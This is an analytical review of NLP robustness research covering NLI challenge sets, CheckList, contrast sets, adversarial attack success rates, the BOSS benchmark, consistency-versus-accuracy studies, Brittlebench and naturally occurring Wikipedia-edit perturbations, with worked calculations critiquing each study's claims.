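| ANLI, round 3 | 49.6% | 52.7% |
| HANS, lexical overlap | 98.9% | 99.0% |
| HANS, subsequence | 70.3% | 97.8% |
| HANS, constituent | 71.2% | 79.1% |
| SNLI-hard | 85.5% | 74.1% |
| Breaking NLI (single-word changes) | 97.9% | 78.3% |

Gupta and colleagues conclude that better training data is a promising route to robust NLI. The HANS results support this, particularly the rise from 70% to 98% on subsequences. Their other evidence is weaker, because they judge robustness by the gap between in-domain and challenge accuracy, and the WANLI model scores only 78.3% in-domain. They count its drop of just 4 points on SNLI-hard as a success, but it is still 11 points less accurate there than the best model trained on SNLI. That model would be the better choice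 on SNLI-hard for a user who wants correct answers, even though the gap measure rates it as less robust.

One likely reason sentiment models passed when NLI models failed is that film reviews state the answer more openly. To flip a review, an editor usually has to change the words that express the opinion, such as "gripping" to "tedious", and a classifier that relies on those words will change its prediction too. In HANS, the words stay the same while the relation between them changes. Passing the IMDB set is therefore weak evidence that a model can handle reviews in which no single word expresses the opinion.

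Length again looks like a minor factor. On the stress tests for NLI, the best model's accuracy fell from about 91% on ordinary pairs to 89.5% when the two sentences differed greatly in length, and to 76.8% when the test added distracting negations.

### CheckList and contrast sets

CheckList, a method from 2020, works like the small checks that programmers run on each part of a program. Each test targets one skill with many similar sentences, usually made from a template. Gupta and colleagues ran 53 such tests on models trained to spot duplicate questions. In one test, the model must decide whether "Is Elizabeth beating Adam?" means the same as "Is Adam beating Elizabeth?"

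All 19 models scored above 89% on the ordinary test set. On CheckList, overall accuracy fell as low as 51%, and the best models reached 95% on fewer than half of the tests. Larger models generally did better, but the gains levelled off, and two newer models with 13 billion parameters did no better than T5.

On seven of the tests, no model scored above 60%, though at least one of these tests is questionable. As printed, it labels "How can I become less hopeful?" and "How can I become more hopeless?" as different questions, which most readers would dispute. If the scoring used that label, it counted correct answers as wrong.

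These sentences are very short and artificial, but they exposed faults that the ordinary test, made of real questions from the website Quora, had missed. This result is fair evidence for the value of simple tests, though CheckList's failure rates do not estimate how often models fail in real use.

Contrast sets group nearly identical items, some with different correct answers. Contrast set consistency is the share of groups in which a model gets every item right. Gupta and colleagues prompted Flan-T5, an 11-billion-parameter model trained to follow instructions, with eight examples per task. Its consistency was well below its accuracy on the original items. Prompting it to reason step by step did not help on any dataset. Scores were generally low, except on IMDB.

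Some of that gap arises because consistency requires a model to get every item in a group right. If a model gets each item right with probability p, and its errors are independent, it gets a whole group of k items right with probability p^k. For p = 0.9 and k = 4, that is 66%. If the errors aren't independent, the figure could be anywhere from 60%, when no group contains more than one error, to 90%, when the errors all fall in the same groups. A consistency of 66% with an accuracy of 90% therefore doesn't prove that the edited items are harder, but it does show that the model's errors are spread across many groups, which is a problem for anyone who needs it to tell two similar cases apart.

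### A stricter attack success rate

Gupta and colleagues also went back to adversarial attacks, including TextFooler, and changed how to count a success. The usual attack success rate requires only the first of the following conditions, while theirs requires all three:

1. The model now gives a wrong answer.
2. The true label is the same as before the edit.
3. A detector, trained to recognise attacks, takes the text for a genuine one.

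They tested five attacks on models trained on MNLI and AG News, with 100 items from each dataset. GPT-4 judged whether the true label had changed. The detector was a BERT model trained on ordinary texts and on TextFooler's edits of them.

Attack success rates fell sharply. TextFooler's rate against GPT2-XL on MNLI fell from 94.9% to 6%. The rate for DeepWordBug, a misspelling attack, fell by 51.5 points on MNLI and 20.3 points on AG News.

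The fall from 94.9% to 6% has two causes. Many edits changed the correct answer, so the model was right to change its own. On MNLI, TextFooler's edits did this to about 40% of texts, averaged over the 19 models. The detector caught most of the rest. Roughly, of 95 apparent successes per 100 texts, 40 had changed labels and 6 remained at the end, so the detector must have caught about 49.

Without the detector, the attack would still succeed on roughly 55% of texts, which is not reassuring. That figure is closer to a measure of the model's own robustness than the 6%, which describes the model with the detector in place.

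The choice of dataset affects the first cause. On AG News the edits changed the label of 11% to 32% of texts, depending on the attack, while most attacks on MNLI changed about 40% or more. A human annotator also found 35% of TextFooler's MNLI edits too garbled or ambiguous to label, compared with 12% on AG News. An MNLI hypothesis has about 10 words, and whether it follows from the premise may depend on any one of them, whereas replacing a few of the roughly 40 words in a news item with synonyms seldom changes its topic.

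The estimates are rough for several reasons. With 100 texts, a measured rate of 6% is compatible with anything from about 3% to 12%. GPT-4's judgements had an estimated error of 10% to 20%. If it errs equally often in both directions, a measured rate m and an error rate e imply a true rate of

(m − e) / (1 − 2e),

so a measured 40% means a true rate of 33% to 38%. The judge's mistakes alone can't explain the finding.

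The detector raises bigger doubts. It was trained on TextFooler's own edits, so the 6% is close to a best case for the defence. On MNLI, it still caught 40% to 84% of the edits from attacks it had not seen, except BAE, which uses BERT to propose replacements. It missed most of BAE's edits. None of the attacks was designed to evade the detector. They stopped as soon as the classifier changed its answer, but an attacker who knew about the detector could have kept searching. The detector also flagged 6.6% of genuine MNLI texts as attacks, a rate that would produce 660 false alarms a day in a service that handles 10,000 honest requests daily.

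### BOSS and the deliberate choice of hard test sets

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023) made a similar complaint about the usual pairings in *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP* and built a replacement called BOSS. It covers five tasks, each with one training set and three out-of-domain test sets.

Their survey of 25 earlier works suggests why a replacement seemed necessary. All nine works that tested sentiment classifiers used film reviews, and only three of them included tweets. Yuan and colleagues say researchers had mostly picked datasets for their popularity, and they make the same criticism of GLUE-X, a benchmark that adds out-of-domain test sets to GLUE's tasks. For sentiment, GLUE-X trains on SST-2 and tests on IMDB, Yelp and Amazon. All three pairings are among the 14 solved ones, as is its pairing of MNLI with SNLI.

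For sentiment, BOSS began with seven candidate datasets. Yuan and colleagues chose Amazon reviews for training because they were plentiful and covered 29 kinds of product. To measure how similar the datasets were, they turned every text into a vector, averaged the vectors in each dataset and compared the averages. IMDB and SST scored 84.6 out of 100, one of the highest similarities among the candidates. The researchers then trained a T5 model on the Amazon reviews and tested it on all the candidates. They kept at most one dataset from each source, preferring those on which accuracy fell the most.

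| Test set | Average words | Accuracy | In BOSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon (in-domain) | 55 | 90.9% | training source |
| DSC (product reviews) | 130 | 95.6% | no |
| IMDB | 229 | 92.7% | no |
| Yelp | 132 | 89.3% | no |
| SST | 19 | 75.2% | yes |
| SemEval (tweets) | 20 | 49.9% | yes |
| DynaSent (adversarial) | 14 | 47.4% | yes |

A tester who used the three rejected datasets would report an average of 92.5% and call the model robust. The same model averages 57.5% on BOSS's three test sets. Part of the difference comes from the labels, because DSC and IMDB, unlike the other datasets, have no neutral texts. But the model lost less than 2 points on Yelp, which does have them.

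The hard datasets are also the ones with short texts. A model trained on medium-length reviews did well on long reviews but badly on single sentences. A reviewer repeats the verdict several times in a long review but may only hint at it in a single sentence. Because Yuan and colleagues chose datasets for their difficulty, their sentiment benchmark contains no long out-of-domain texts.

In the other tasks, text length is a poor predictor of scores. A T5 model trained on SQuAD scored 73.2 on TriviaQA, where passages average 673 words, and 64.5 on Natural Questions, where they average 159. It scored 51.2 on adversarial questions about passages of the same length as SQuAD's. For NLI, BOSS does include very long texts. ContractNLI's premises are whole contracts of about 1,700 words, and a model trained on MNLI scored 37.1% on them. It did no better on ANLI (36.2%), where the premises average 54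 words.

The similarity measure uses averaged vectors, which mainly capture what the texts are about. DynaSent is even closer to Yelp (similarity 89.0) than IMDB is to SST, yet the same model scored 89% on Yelp and 47% on DynaSent. Two datasets can both be about restaurants and still differ in what makes an opinion hard to detect, so a match in topic is not enough to make a test set representative.

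Yuan and colleagues used BOSS to re-test five methods that are supposed to improve robustness, including one that randomly swaps and deletes words in the training texts and one, FreeLB, that trains the model on slightly disturbed word vectors. FreeLB was the best and helped on more than half of the datasets, but usually by a point or two. None of the five beat ordinary fine-tuning on every dataset. Yuan and colleagues did not run the same code on the old pairings, so we can't tell how much the new data contributed to the weak results. However, the old pairings left so little room for improvement that they could hardly have settled the matter.

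The choice of data also changed the apparent link between in-domain and out-of-domain accuracy. On easy pairings the two are nearly equal. Yuan and colleagues trained models of different sizes for different lengths of time and found three patterns:

- In sentiment analysis and most other classification tests, out-of-domain accuracy rose in a straight line with in-domain accuracy, but more slowly.
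- In question answering it rose slowly at first and then much faster.
- In NLI it fell before it rose, making a V.

They suggest that NLI models first learn a shortcut, such as counting shared words, and only later learn the task. That is plausible, but accuracy on ANLI stays between 28% and 38% throughout the V, close to the 33% expected from guessing. The initial fall may show little more than that ANLI's writers succeeded in writing examples that the shortcut gets wrong.

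BOSS's datasets were chosen partly because a fine-tuned T5 fails on them, but they weren't chosen to be hard for OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo. This favoured gpt-3.5-turbo when the two were compared. Given a few examples, it scored 77.2% on DynaSent, against 47.4% for the fine-tuned T5, though it scored lower than T5 on the Amazon reviews. Because of how the datasets were chosen, BOSS scores are also a poor guide to how often a fine-tuned model fails on text that nobody selected for difficulty.

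### The same datasets in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use the solved pairings. *Do Student LLMs Inherit OOD Robustness?* (2026) trains on MNLI and tests on SNLI, and does the same with SST-2 and Yelp. It also includes HANS, tweets and NewsQA, which leave more room to find robustness failures. *Similarity-Distance-Magnitude Activations* (2025) trains on film reviews and tests on tweets, one of the sentiment shifts that remained difficult.

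Several test sets are necessary because the choice of dataset can change which model scores higher. Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, fine-tuned models on 128 examples from MNLI or SNLI and tested each on seven other datasets. Two of the models trained on MNLI had similar in-domain scores, 89.0% for OPT-30B and 87.4% for OLMo2-32B. But OPT led by 21 points on SciTail, a set of science questions, and trailed by 15 on ANLI and 18 on PAWS. (The scoring used two classes, so these ANLI results aren't comparable with those above.) Boglioni and colleagues also checked whether doing unusually well on one test set, given the in-domain score, went with doing well on another, and found no general pattern.

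The same applies to judging a method. *Can We Do Interpretable NLI with Graphs Based on Atomic Propositions?* (2026) replaces the text with a graph of the facts in it before classifying. This lowered the score by 1.9 points on SNLI and by 9 to 14 points on ANLI, so testing on SNLI alone would have shown only a small loss.

Newer models do much better on ANLI but haven't solved it. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (Talman and Chatzikyriakidis, 2026) reports scores of 71.4% for GPT-4o, 75.2% for Qwen3.8-27B and 77.9% for Grok 4.7, averaged over the three rounds. The best scores in the 2023 re-test average about 56%. The comparison did not include the strongest models of late 2026, so the current best is probably higher. Grok was tested on only 400 items per task, and it scored 71.8% on MNLI, compared with 87.8% for a small RoBERTa model trained on that dataset. A model trained on neither dataset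 has no in-domain score, so its robustness can't be measured in the old way, as the drop from in-domain to out-of-domain performance.

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis then deleted every noun from the texts, which often leaves a person unable to answer. They measured how much of a model's advantage over guessing survived:

R = 100 × (s_pert − c) / (s_clean − c),

where s_clean and s_pert are the scores before and after the deletion and c is the score from guessing. RoBERTa kept 72% of its advantage on MNLI, which works out at an accuracy of about 73% without a single noun. On ANLI, a larger RoBERTa kept 24%. Every other model that answered without first reasoning showed the same contrast, with 36% to 70% kept on MNLI and 14% to 29% on ANLI. Only Grok, which reasons before it answers, kept similar shares on both.

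A model that still answers correctly without the nouns is probably using leftover cues, such as a "not" in the hypothesis. It might also have memorised MNLI, so Talman and Chatzikyriakidis wrote 368 new items that no model could have seen. They found that all eight large language models kept more of their advantage on new items in MNLI's style than on new items without its usual cues. They also found no sign that models did better on altered items whose source text was in the training data. A high robustness score on MNLI can therefore come from cues that people left in the items when they wrote them.

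Scoring related items together still reveals faults that overall accuracy doesn't show. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) tests models on ordering puzzles and an equivalent version of each. GPT-5-mini's accuracy was similar on the originals (70%) and the equivalents (72%), but it solved both versions of only 54.6% of the puzzles, barely more than the 50.4% expected if its successes on the two versions were independent. It solved only one version of about a third of the puzzles.

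## Easy tasks and stable answers: one study across six datasets

Researchers mostly measure output consistency on hard questions. Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, argue that this makes models look more brittle than they are. In their view, a model gives stable answers when it has mastered a task, so a model that has mastered an easy dataset such as IMDB will also be consistent on it. They think robustness research has too few datasets like IMDB, which critics usually consider too easy for a robustness test.

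### The case for testing easy tasks

They tested nine open-weight models (models that anyone can download) on 100 items from each of six datasets.

| Dataset | Question | Answer options | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | Is this review positive or negative? | 2 | 97% |
| BoolQ | a yes/no question about a passage | 2 | 92% |
| MMLU | exam questions from many subjects | 4 | 76% |
| RewardBench | Which of two replies is better? | 2 | 73% |
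| MMLU-Pro | a harder version of MMLU | up to 10 | 61% |
| GPQA | graduate-level science questions | 4 | 45% |

Each model answered every item in 24 configurations, which combined two wordings of the prompt template, two or four worked examples, two temperatures (a setting for how random the output is) and three noise conditions. The prompt had either no noise, a character such as a tab in place of each space, or a random string at both ends. An item counts as consistent only if all 24 answers agree, whether right or wrong.

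On IMDB, the models scored 95% to 97% accuracy and were consistent on 81% to 94% of the reviews. Both accuracy and consistency were lowest on GPQA. Across all model-dataset pairs, accuracy explained 92.4% of the variance in consistency, and each extra point of accuracy went with about 1.05 extra points of consistency.

The reasoning is that almost any change, even a stray tab, can alter the output when a model is nearly split between two answers, while small changes make no difference on easy questions. Hard tests contain many questions where the model is nearly split, so a study that uses only hard tests will report brittleness everywhere. People who want to deploy a model care more about tasks it already does well. In terms of the weighting identity, robustness studies give easy items too little weight and so underestimate average consistency on the target text.

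Two other results fit this account. No single change was especially harmful, and each setting explained at most 0.5% of the variation in scores. *Beyond Prompt Engineering* (2026) also reports that, across 132,000 variations, prompts with higher average performance were more stable when the style changed.

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues conclude that researchers could put less effort into measuring robustness separately, because robustness will probably improve along with performance. They also conclude that models are already reliable enough to deploy on older, easier tasks.

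### The random baseline

High accuracy guarantees some consistency by itself, so the researchers compared their results with a random baseline. It assumes that a model with accuracy p gets each of the 24 answers right with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that all 24 are right is then p²⁴. For a model with 96% accuracy, this is

0.96²⁴ ≈ 0.38.

The baseline for the nine models on IMDB ranged from 33% to 54%, far below their actual consistency. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues take the gap as a sign of robustness beyond what high accuracy would produce by chance.

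However, the baseline assumes that every review is equally hard. A model that is always right on 95% of reviews and guesses between two labels at random on the other 5% would have an accuracy of 95% + 2.5% = 97.5%. It would be consistent on about 95% of reviews, because 24 random guesses almost never all agree. The baseline for 97.5% accuracy is 0.975²⁴, or about 54%, which is 41 points lower. The average gap on IMDB was similar, at 43 points.

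Uneven difficulty always has this effect. If item i has probability p_i of a correct answer, the expected share of items with 24 correct answers is the average of p_i²⁴. This is at least as large as the 24th power of the average p_i, and the two are equal only when every item is equally hard. Realistic datasets will therefore tend to exceed the baseline. The study's plots suggest that IMDB is uneven in this way, with most reviews showing no variation and a long tail of unstable ones.

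The imaginary model is consistent on 95% of reviews, so the example doesn't undermine the measured consistency on IMDB. But it does show that the gap above the baseline is evidence only that some reviews are easier than others.

### Guessing and the number of answer options

The 92.4% may also owe something to the format of the questions. Suppose a model knows the answers to a share k of the items and guesses the rest at random among m options. Its consistency is about k, since 24 guesses almost never agree, and its accuracy is

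A = k + (1 − k)/m.

When k = 50%, accuracy is 75% with two options and 55% with ten, although consistency is the same in both cases. The relationship between accuracy and consistency therefore depends on the number of options.

Solving for k gives the consistency implied by each dataset's average accuracy: 94% on IMDB, 84% on BoolQ, 68% on MMLU, 57% on MMLU-Pro, 46% on RewardBench and 27% on GPQA. Across the six datasets, accuracy explains about 88% of the variance in consistency. A crude model in which language models either know an answer or guess thus comes close to the published figure, without assuming that mastery brings any extra stability. Real models were slightly less consistent. The published gaps imply an average consistency of roughly 88% on IMDB and 78% on BoolQ.

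Wrong answers may strengthen the correlation further. On a two-option question, a model that is always wrong always gives the same answer and counts as consistent. On GPQA, it can switch among three wrong answers. The two easiest datasets have two options and most of the harder ones have more, so difficulty is partly confounded with format. RewardBench is the only hard dataset with two options. A cleaner test would vary difficulty while keeping the number of options fixed.

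The researchers also measured how much the correctness of a model's answers to each item varied, which treats all wrong answers alike. They found much the same pattern when they counted only the items that a model always got right. But the share of such items can't exceed the model's accuracy, so it was likely to rise as accuracy rose.

### Tables in 35 formats

For further support, Ashury-Tahan and colleagues turned to ToRR, a benchmark of ten datasets about tables that several of them had helped build. In *The Mighty ToRR*, Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models on each question with its table in 35 forms. They wrote the table in seven formats, such as HTML and JSON, and either kept the layout of each or changed it in one of four ways, such as shuffling the rows. The robustness score is 1 minus the average gap between a question's best and worst scores.

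On WikiTQ, a set of questions about Wikipedia tables, most models scored 80% to 90% and had robustness of around 75%. On FinQA, which requires calculations from financial reports, models typically scored about 40% and had robustness of about 50%. Models were more robust on the easier dataset, as the argument implies.

The relationship between performance and robustness is less consistent when each dataset is examined separately. Calculated from the published scores, the correlation across the 14 models is 0.98 on WikiTQ but −0.1 on FinQA. Llama 3.1 8B accounts for most of the difference. It scored just 4% on FinQA but had the highest robustness of any model, 63%, because scores that are almost always zero can't vary much. Without that model, the FinQA correlation is 0.6.

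The 2026 paper also reports a correlation of 0.91 on ToRR "at the dataset level". Correlating the 14 models' overall performance and robustness scores gives the same number, so the reported correlation probably compares models, not datasets. If so, it shows that models that perform better on table tasks also give steadier answers on them, but it doesn't support the intended claim that easier tasks bring steadier answers.

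*The Mighty ToRR* (2025) drew a more pessimistic conclusion from the same data. It describes all 14 models as brittle, and even the best had an overall robustness of only 0.70. The two papers are compatible, since the tasks were hard and the best overall performance was only 0.50. But on WikiTQ, where GPT-4o scored 91%, an average item's score still varied by 25 points between its best and worst formats.

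### Equal accuracy, unequal consistency

Two models can be about equally accurate but differ widely in consistency. On BoolQ, the OpenAI models gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b differed by about one point in accuracy, but the larger model never changed its answer on 78 of 100 questions, compared with 56 for the smaller. Each gave roughly 140 wrong answers out of 2,400, but the smaller model's were spread over more questions. On MMLU, a 6-point lead in accuracy came with a 40-point lead in consistency.

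Ashury-Tahan and colleagues acknowledge these cases and call the effect of the model modest compared with that of the task. This fairly describes the whole chart, which runs from GPQA to IMDB, but someone choosing a model for one task is concerned with only a small part of it. On IMDB, accuracy varied by 2 points between models while consistency varied by 13, so 6 to 19 reviews per hundred had unstable verdicts, depending on the model. Accuracy alone would have missed this threefold difference, which is a good reason to keep measuring consistency on easy tasks.

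The 24 configurations are also mild, since they change the instructions and formatting around a question but not the wording of the question itself. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reworded questions, checked that each version kept the original meaning, and gave them to 13 models. Stronger models were generally more consistent, which supports the argument. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Qwen3-0.6B had 63% accuracy and gave conflicting results on 48% of the problems. Even GPT-4.1, with 94% accuracy, still gave conflicting results on 15%.

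A model can also be consistent without being accurate. On SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions, two small models each had about 1% accuracy. Llama 3.1 8B gave conflicting results on 4% of the questions, but Qwen3-1.7B did so on 47%. The Llama model was consistent because it nearly always declined to answer.

A smaller study, *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025), found the largest drop on easy questions. Mistral-7B lost 10 points on the easy half of a science quiz when the questions were reworded, while losses on the hard half were 6 to 7 points. The study tested only two small models, so it is a weak counterexample.

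Ashury-Tahan and colleagues left out closed models because of cost. They also caution that their conclusions may not hold under strong adversarial attacks, and TextFooler's success against BERT on IMDB suggests that the conclusions don't hold under such attacks.

### From IMDB to harder reviews

This study tested sentiment analysis on 100 film reviews from IMDB, so it doesn't show that language models have mastered the task or that they would give stable answers about a company's customer emails. IMDB reviews tend to state their verdict, but a customer may write only "Third technician this month, and the kitchen is still cold" and leave the verdict implied.

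If consistency follows accuracy, it should fall on such texts whenever accuracy does. Suppose a model scores 97% on IMDB but 77% on reviews that only imply an opinion. With a slope of 1.05, its consistency would be about 21 points lower on the implied opinions. A gap that large between two sentiment datasets is quite possible, as Yuan and colleagues found with IMDB and DynaSent, so a model that has mastered one kind of sentiment text may not have mastered another.

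### Datasets that no longer separate models

A saturated benchmark has a further weakness, which is that it can hardly tell good models apart. Xiao, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Are All the Datasets in Benchmark Necessary?*, measured this for nine text classification datasets. They trained four types of model on each and calculated the standard deviation of the four scores. A scaled version also takes account of how much room is left at the top:

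scaled spread = standard deviation × (100 − average score).

DBpedia, a popular dataset for sorting encyclopedia entries, separated the models least. All four scored between 98.8% and 99.3%, with a standard deviation of 0.22. Yelp was next, with a standard deviation of 0.84. IMDB (2.33) and MR (2.69) had similar spreads despite the tenfold difference in length. Using published leaderboards, Xiao and colleagues also found that SST-2 and MultiNLI separated the top systems poorly. Such datasets have the same defect as the 14 solved pairings.

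They then asked whether a dataset's properties could predict how well it would separate models before anyone trained a model on it. They cut the nine datasets into 987 slices, trained the four models on each slice and fitted predictors to 700 of the slices. On the other 287, the best predictions of the scaled spread had a rank correlation of 0.87 with the true values. The most useful properties were how strongly particular words are associated with particular labels, average length, and ease of reading.

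Length does carry information, but a property's importance here is the number of times a decision-tree program used it, which doesn't indicate whether longer texts separate models better or worse. The test slices also came from the same nine datasets as the training slices, so the accuracy of the predictions on an entirely new dataset is unknown.

Saturation can hide real failures too. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, observe that researchers tend to abandon a benchmark once scores level off at around 90% to 95% and to blame the remaining errors on bad labels. To test that explanation, they corrected or removed faulty questions in samples from 15 older benchmarks. On most of the benchmarks, bad questions caused more than half of the apparent failures. But for most of the tasks, no model they tested got every remaining question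 right.

One of the remaining failures is on a question about a person who stirs coffee with a pen, which turns out badly "because it got full of ink". Most of the models, including o3-mini, answered incorrectly when asked whether "it" is the pen or the coffee. These were the leading models in January 2025, and newer ones may do better. The result is still a reason not to treat a score of 95% as proof that a model is ready for work in which every error has serious consequences.

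### Brittlebench and the opposite emphasis

Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) reach nearly the opposite conclusion in *Brittlebench*, writing that robustness "cannot be inferred from mean performance alone". Their main tests cover six multiple-choice benchmarks, including MMLU and GPQA, and eight models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. They added typos and stray spaces, padded prompts with quotation marks or blank lines, inserted personas and emotional phrases, and paraphrased the questions.

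The worst change to individual words lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by 6.5 points and GPT-5's by 9.3 points, averaged over the benchmarks. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, which probably made it look worse. Padding lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score by over 21 points. Paraphrasing did little harm to most models, though it lowered GPT-5's score by up to 5.7 points.

A single change to the prompts altered the ranking of the six open-weight models in 63% of cases. For example, Qwen3-8B led the smaller Qwen3-4B by 78.5% to 75.7% on clean prompts but trailed it by 62.0% to 68.5% on prompts with five quotation marks at each end.

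These results partly support the link between performance and robustness. Across the eight models, the correlation between clean accuracy and average loss is −0.85, calculated from the published averages, so more accurate models tended to lose less. Most of that correlation comes from Llama 3.1 8B, which had by far the lowest accuracy and the largest loss. Among the other seven models, the correlation is only −0.3.

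The two papers also measure different things. Romanou and colleagues split the variance in a model's correctness into two parts:

total variance = variance between items + average variance within items.

The first part reflects some questions being harder than others, and the second reflects a model answering one version of a question correctly and another version incorrectly. The study's brittleness score is the second part's share of the total. It was about half for most of the open-weight models and over a quarter for the commercial ones.

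The two measures can give very different impressions of the same model. The imaginary model from the baseline calculation is always right on 95% of items and has a 50% chance of being right on each of the others. Its total variance is 0.975 × 0.025 ≈ 0.0244, and the variance within items is 0.05 × 0.25 = 0.0125, or 51% of the total. The model looks ready for use by the first paper's measure because it is consistent on 95% of items, yet the second paper's measure attributes half of its variance to the wording of the prompt. Both descriptions are correct, because the total variance is very small.

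This also helps explain why brittleness accounted for over half of the variance on MMLU and GPQA. Romanou and colleagues attribute this to saturation, meaning that the models know the material about equally well and so differ mainly in their sensitivity to wording. That is plausible for MMLU, but less so for GPQA, where the nine models in the other study averaged 45%. Guessing is a simpler explanation there, because a model that guesses will change its answer between versions of a question. Brittleness can therefore account for a large share of the variance either because a test is nearly solved or because it is far too hard.

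The size of the losses depends on how severe the changes are. By default, the typo program gives every word a 50% chance of being altered. A language model judge found that nearly all the altered questions could still be answered, but people don't usually type text that damaged. The other study's 24 configurations have the opposite problem, because they contain no misspelled words. To estimate how often a model will fail in use, a tester would need changes that occur naturally.

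## Wikipedia edits and other errors that occur naturally

A natural perturbation is a change that people or ordinary processes make to a text, such as a Wikipedia edit or a mistake in a speech transcript. A synthetic perturbation is one that a researcher generates for a test, such as Brittlebench's typos or TextFooler's synonym swaps. Natural perturbations are hard to collect because the tester needs the text from before and after the change and has to know that the correct answer stayed the same.

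Many reading-comprehension benchmarks take their passages from Wikipedia, which keeps past versions of its articles. In *Pay Attention to Real World Perturbations!*, Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2025) used these past versions to build edited copies of nine benchmarks. They tested 42 models: 16 encoder models (BERT and similar models), four sizes of Flan-T5, and 22 large language models, including GPT-4o.

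### How the passages were replaced

The pipeline has four steps.

1. **Collect the edits.** A program goes through the history of every article behind a benchmark's test passages and compares each version with the one just before it. It keeps paragraphs that an editor modified and ignores those added or deleted whole. Both versions must be longer than 500 characters, the minimum that SQuAD's builders had used.
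2. **Match the passages.** The program looks for the benchmark's passages among the earlier versions and takes the version that followed. If a passage matches several times, it picks one match at random.
3. **Check the answers.** A revised passage stays only if it has at least one question for which every accepted answer still appears in the text. For questions that the passage can't answer, the plausible wrong answers have to survive instead.
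4. **Pair the tests.** Each model answers the same questions twice, once with the old passage and once with the new one.

Five hundred characters is about 80 words, so these passages are at least four times as long as the average SST-2 sentence.

The third step checks only that the words of the answer still appear in the passage. Suppose a passage says that diplomats signed a treaty in Vienna, and an editor corrects this to Paris. If Vienna also appears elsewhere in the passage, the question of where they signed it stays in the test with Vienna as its answer, and a model that correctly answers Paris is marked wrong.

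### Small losses on the full test sets

On the full test sets, the encoder models lost 0.2% to 1.0% of their score on SQuAD 1.1 and 0.4% to 1.5% on SQuAD 2.0, which adds unanswerable questions. Flan-T5 and the language models mostly lost similar amounts, and two of them improved slightly on one of the datasets, but Falcon-7B lost 5.4% on SQuAD 2.0.

Some larger changes cancel out in these averages. On SQuAD 2.0's answerable questions, the encoders lost 1.4% to 3.1%, while ten of the 16 improved on the unanswerable ones. This is probably because edits make a model more likely to reply that a question has no answer, which is wrong for answerable questions and right for unanswerable ones. Wu and colleagues also found 85 pairs of passages on which at least two encoders went from a wrong answer to a right one. A net loss of 1% is the number of new errors minus the number of corrected ones, as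 a share of all answers, so more than 1% of the answers changed.

Many edits also miss the part of the passage that matters. To study this, the researchers took 384 questions from SQuAD 2.0 that at least one encoder answered correctly before the edit and wrongly after it. They compared these with 384 random questions that every encoder answered correctly both times. Among the answerable questions, the edit had left the answer sentence untouched in 34.5% of the failures and 71.5% of the stable cases. The ratio of the odds is

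(65.5 / 34.5) / (28.5 / 71.5) ≈ 4.8,

so the odds of a failure were nearly five times as high when an editor had touched the answer sentence.

The type of edit made little difference to whether a model failed. Annotators sorted the edits into categories such as copy editing, elaboration and vandalism, and found roughly the same mix among failures and stable cases. The number of characters changed also barely predicted failure. Copy editing, which is meant to improve a passage, was involved in over 40% of the failures, mainly because it is common and often alters the answer sentence.

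SQuAD is now an easy benchmark, and the losses were larger on harder ones. The table shows the average relative loss of 13 language models on the other seven datasets. A fall from 80% to 72%, for example, is a relative loss of 10%.

| Dataset | Questions | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | yes/no questions | 3.9% |
| HotpotQA | combine facts from several paragraphs | 4.7% |
| TyDi QA | asked by people seeking information | 8.6% |
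| AdversarialQA (three sets) | written to fool a model | 11.0%, 11.1% and 12.7% |
| DROP | counting and arithmetic | 22.2% |

Nobody selected these questions for how hard they become after editing, so the results are better evidence of a problem than anything on SQuAD. They also fit the view that models give steadier answers on easy tasks. The figure for DROP is less trustworthy than the others. An answer there may be a sum or a difference, so an editor who updates one of the numbers changes the correct answer, though the old one may still appear in the passage. The researchers had people check the edited questions only for SQuAD 2.0. Several of the reported losses on DROP are also simple fractions (22.22%, 20.0% and 18.18%), so the test may have had few questions.

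### Challenge sets built from failures

The most alarming results come from two challenge sets, which Wu and colleagues built to see whether newer models share the encoders' weaknesses. For each pair of passages, a program counted the encoder failures that the change caused across all the questions. It then swapped the passages, treating the later version as the original, and counted again. It kept whichever direction produced more failures and discarded every question on which no encoder had failed. A last step kept only pairs whose "original" passage appears in SQuAD. This left 234 questions from SQuAD 1.1 and 442 from SQuAD 2.0.

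Every newer model did worse on the altered passages. GPT-4o fell from 93.2% to 85.9% on the first set and from 80.1% to 75.1% on the second. Llama 3.1 8B fell from 87.6% to 73.9% on the first set. Falcon-7B had the largest relative loss, 28% on the second set, though its score fell only 9 points, from 33% to 24%.

The encoders were bound to do badly here, because their own failures decided which questions went in. The newer models had no part in the selection, so their losses do suggest that some edits are difficult for many kinds of model. As with AdvGLUE, however, the losses can't tell a user how often an edit will cause a failure, because the selection left out every question on which no encoder had failed. Suppose the 234 questions came from a full set of 3,000 (an invented figure), and that GPT-4o's net loss on the rest was nil. Its 7.3-point loss would then shrink to

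7.3 × 234 / 3,000 ≈ 0.6 points,

which is about the size of the losses on the full sets. The two findings are therefore compatible.

Faulty questions may also account for some of the newer models' losses. Two people answered questions from 210 of the encoder failures on SQuAD 2.0, seeing only the edited passage, and a third settled disagreements. They found the accepted answer in 86% of cases. That is better than TextFooler, whose edits changed the correct label of about 40% of MNLI items. But careful readers would still lose about 14 points on questions like these, and no newer model lost more than that on either challenge set. This doesn't prove that faulty questions caused the losses, and the people did not check the challenge sets. Testing people on those sets, before and after the edits, would show how much of the loss is due to the models.

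One of the published failures is clearly the models' own mistake. A passage listed notable business graduates of the University of Chicago, including Jon Corzine, a chief executive of Goldman Sachs. An editor added more names, including a former chief operating officer of the bank. When asked which Goldman Sachs CEO had studied there, GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 8B changed their answer from Corzine to the former chief operating officer. The edit was an ordinary, well-meant addition of a kind that a program that swaps letters or synonyms would not make.

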